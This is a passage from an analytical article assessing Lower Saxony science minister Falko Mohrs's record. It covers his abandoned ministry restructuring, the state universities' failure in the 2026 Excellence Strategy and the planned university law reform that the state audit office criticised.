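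A month later Mohrs dropped the plan. According to reports in the political journal Rundblick, the ministry's leadership told staff on 25 June that several long-standing vacancies would remain unfilled for some time and that stabilising the existing structure came first. In *Organisatorische sowie personelle Veränderungen im Niedersächsischen Ministerium für Wissenschaft und Kultur* (2026), Cindy Lutz, a CDU member of the Landtag, cited these reports in a long list of questions to the government.

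Rundblick gave a more political account. It reported that the head of the fourth department had moved to the agriculture ministry after long disagreements with people around Mohrs, and that her deputy, whom it described as close to the SPD, would run the department for now. Lutz asked whether the government had planned the new group partly to create a senior post for a particular person, and had dropped it once the department's top job became free. She also questioned the official justification. A group of units needs a head too, so it is unclear which level of decision-making the change would have removed.

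The ministry's organisation chart from August 2026 showed that the vacancies were real, with acting heads for the fourth department, its personnel unit and its legal unit, and no one in charge of the budget unit. Reorganising personnel and budget work with those posts unfilled would have been risky. But the ministry had described the vacancies as long-standing, so it presumably knew about most of them when it announced the reform in May. The most likely new development since then was the department head's departure, which fits the ministry's explanation and Lutz's suspicion equally well. Favouring Lutz's suspicion would require evidence that somebody had been promised the new post, which she raised with the government only as a question.

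Whatever the reason, Mohrs had more control over this reform than over almost anything else in his record. No outside jury or self-governing university stood in the way, but he dropped the plan within about a month, even though the whole cabinet had announced it. The practical damage may be small. On 7 July, with the old structure still in place, the government announced the 627 million euros for universities, and Lutz asked whether this meant the reform had been unnecessary. It is too early to say, because building with the money will be much harder than announcing it.

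### The excellence competition

Mohrs's most visible setback came in October 2026 in the Excellence Strategy, the national competition that gives selected universities extra funding and the title of excellence. Universities first compete for clusters of excellence, which are large research projects on a single theme. Those with enough clusters may then apply for the title as whole institutions.

In the first stage, in May 2025, Lower Saxony kept its number of clusters, which Mohrs called "a strong result" in MHH's *Excellence Strategy*. MHH and the Leibniz University Hannover qualified on their own, and the University of Oldenburg qualified jointly with the university in Bremen, the neighbouring city-state. In the University of Oldenburg's *Universities of Oldenburg and Bremen join forces*, Mohrs said that the Land had three strong applicants with "fantastic chances" of the title.

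All three Lower Saxony universities failed to win the excellence title, according to Tageblatt's *Kein Exzellenztitel für Hochschulen aus Niedersachsen* (2026). A commission of academics and politicians chose five of the eleven new applicants for permanent funding, according to bildungsklick's *Entscheidungen über neue Exzellenzstandorte getroffen*. Mohrs admitted that the goal had not been reached and drew a comparison with the Olympic Games, according to ntv's *Kein Exzellenztitel in Nordwest* (2026). The universities still intend to carry on with their plans.

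They will have to do so with less money. The title of excellence would have brought MHH alone up to 15 million euros a year, according to MHH's *INSPIREfutureHealth* (2026). That is little compared with the Land's building programme, but it would have paid for researchers and long-term strategy. The title also helps a university recruit.

The result is fairly weak evidence against Mohrs. If the commission had chosen five of the eleven applicants at random, all three from Lower Saxony would have missed out about one time in eight, so their failure need not mean that the Land's universities were much worse than the rest. Lower Saxony had also won no title in the previous round in 2019, when Thümler was minister. The universities write their own applications, and outside experts assess them. A Land can strengthen its universities' research by paying for professors and laboratories, but this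 usually takes longer than the four years Mohrs had been in office.

He is more open to criticism for what he said beforehand. Fewer than half of the applicants could win, and after talk of "fantastic chances", even one title out of three might have looked disappointing. Ministers are, however, expected to cheer on their universities.

### The university law and the next election

The reform of Lower Saxony's university law is the largest unfinished project. In December 2025 Lesemann said that it would go much further than Thümler's amendment, which the Landtag had passed shortly before the end of the previous term. The reform was also to address the rules for voting university leaders out of office.

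In November 2026 the Landesrechnungshof, the Land's independent audit office, warned that the planned law would transfer important decisions, including those on building investments and courses, from the Land to the universities. It argued that the Land would have to pay but would no longer have a say, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Landesrechnungshof warnt vor Reform des Hochschulgesetzes*.

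The auditors feared that Mohrs would give up some of his influence over universities, whereas the CDU held him responsible for quarrels at universities he does not run. Supporters of more independence usually argue that a university knows which buildings and courses it needs and can act faster without waiting for a ministry. The auditors worried that a university spending the Land's money has less reason to be careful with it. A law could partly meet both concerns, for instance by letting universities manage their own projects up to a fixed sum and requiring the Land's approval above it.

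Mohrs and his coalition largely control the content of the bill, unlike the excellence result. The next state election is due in autumn 2027, so they have less than a year to pass it.
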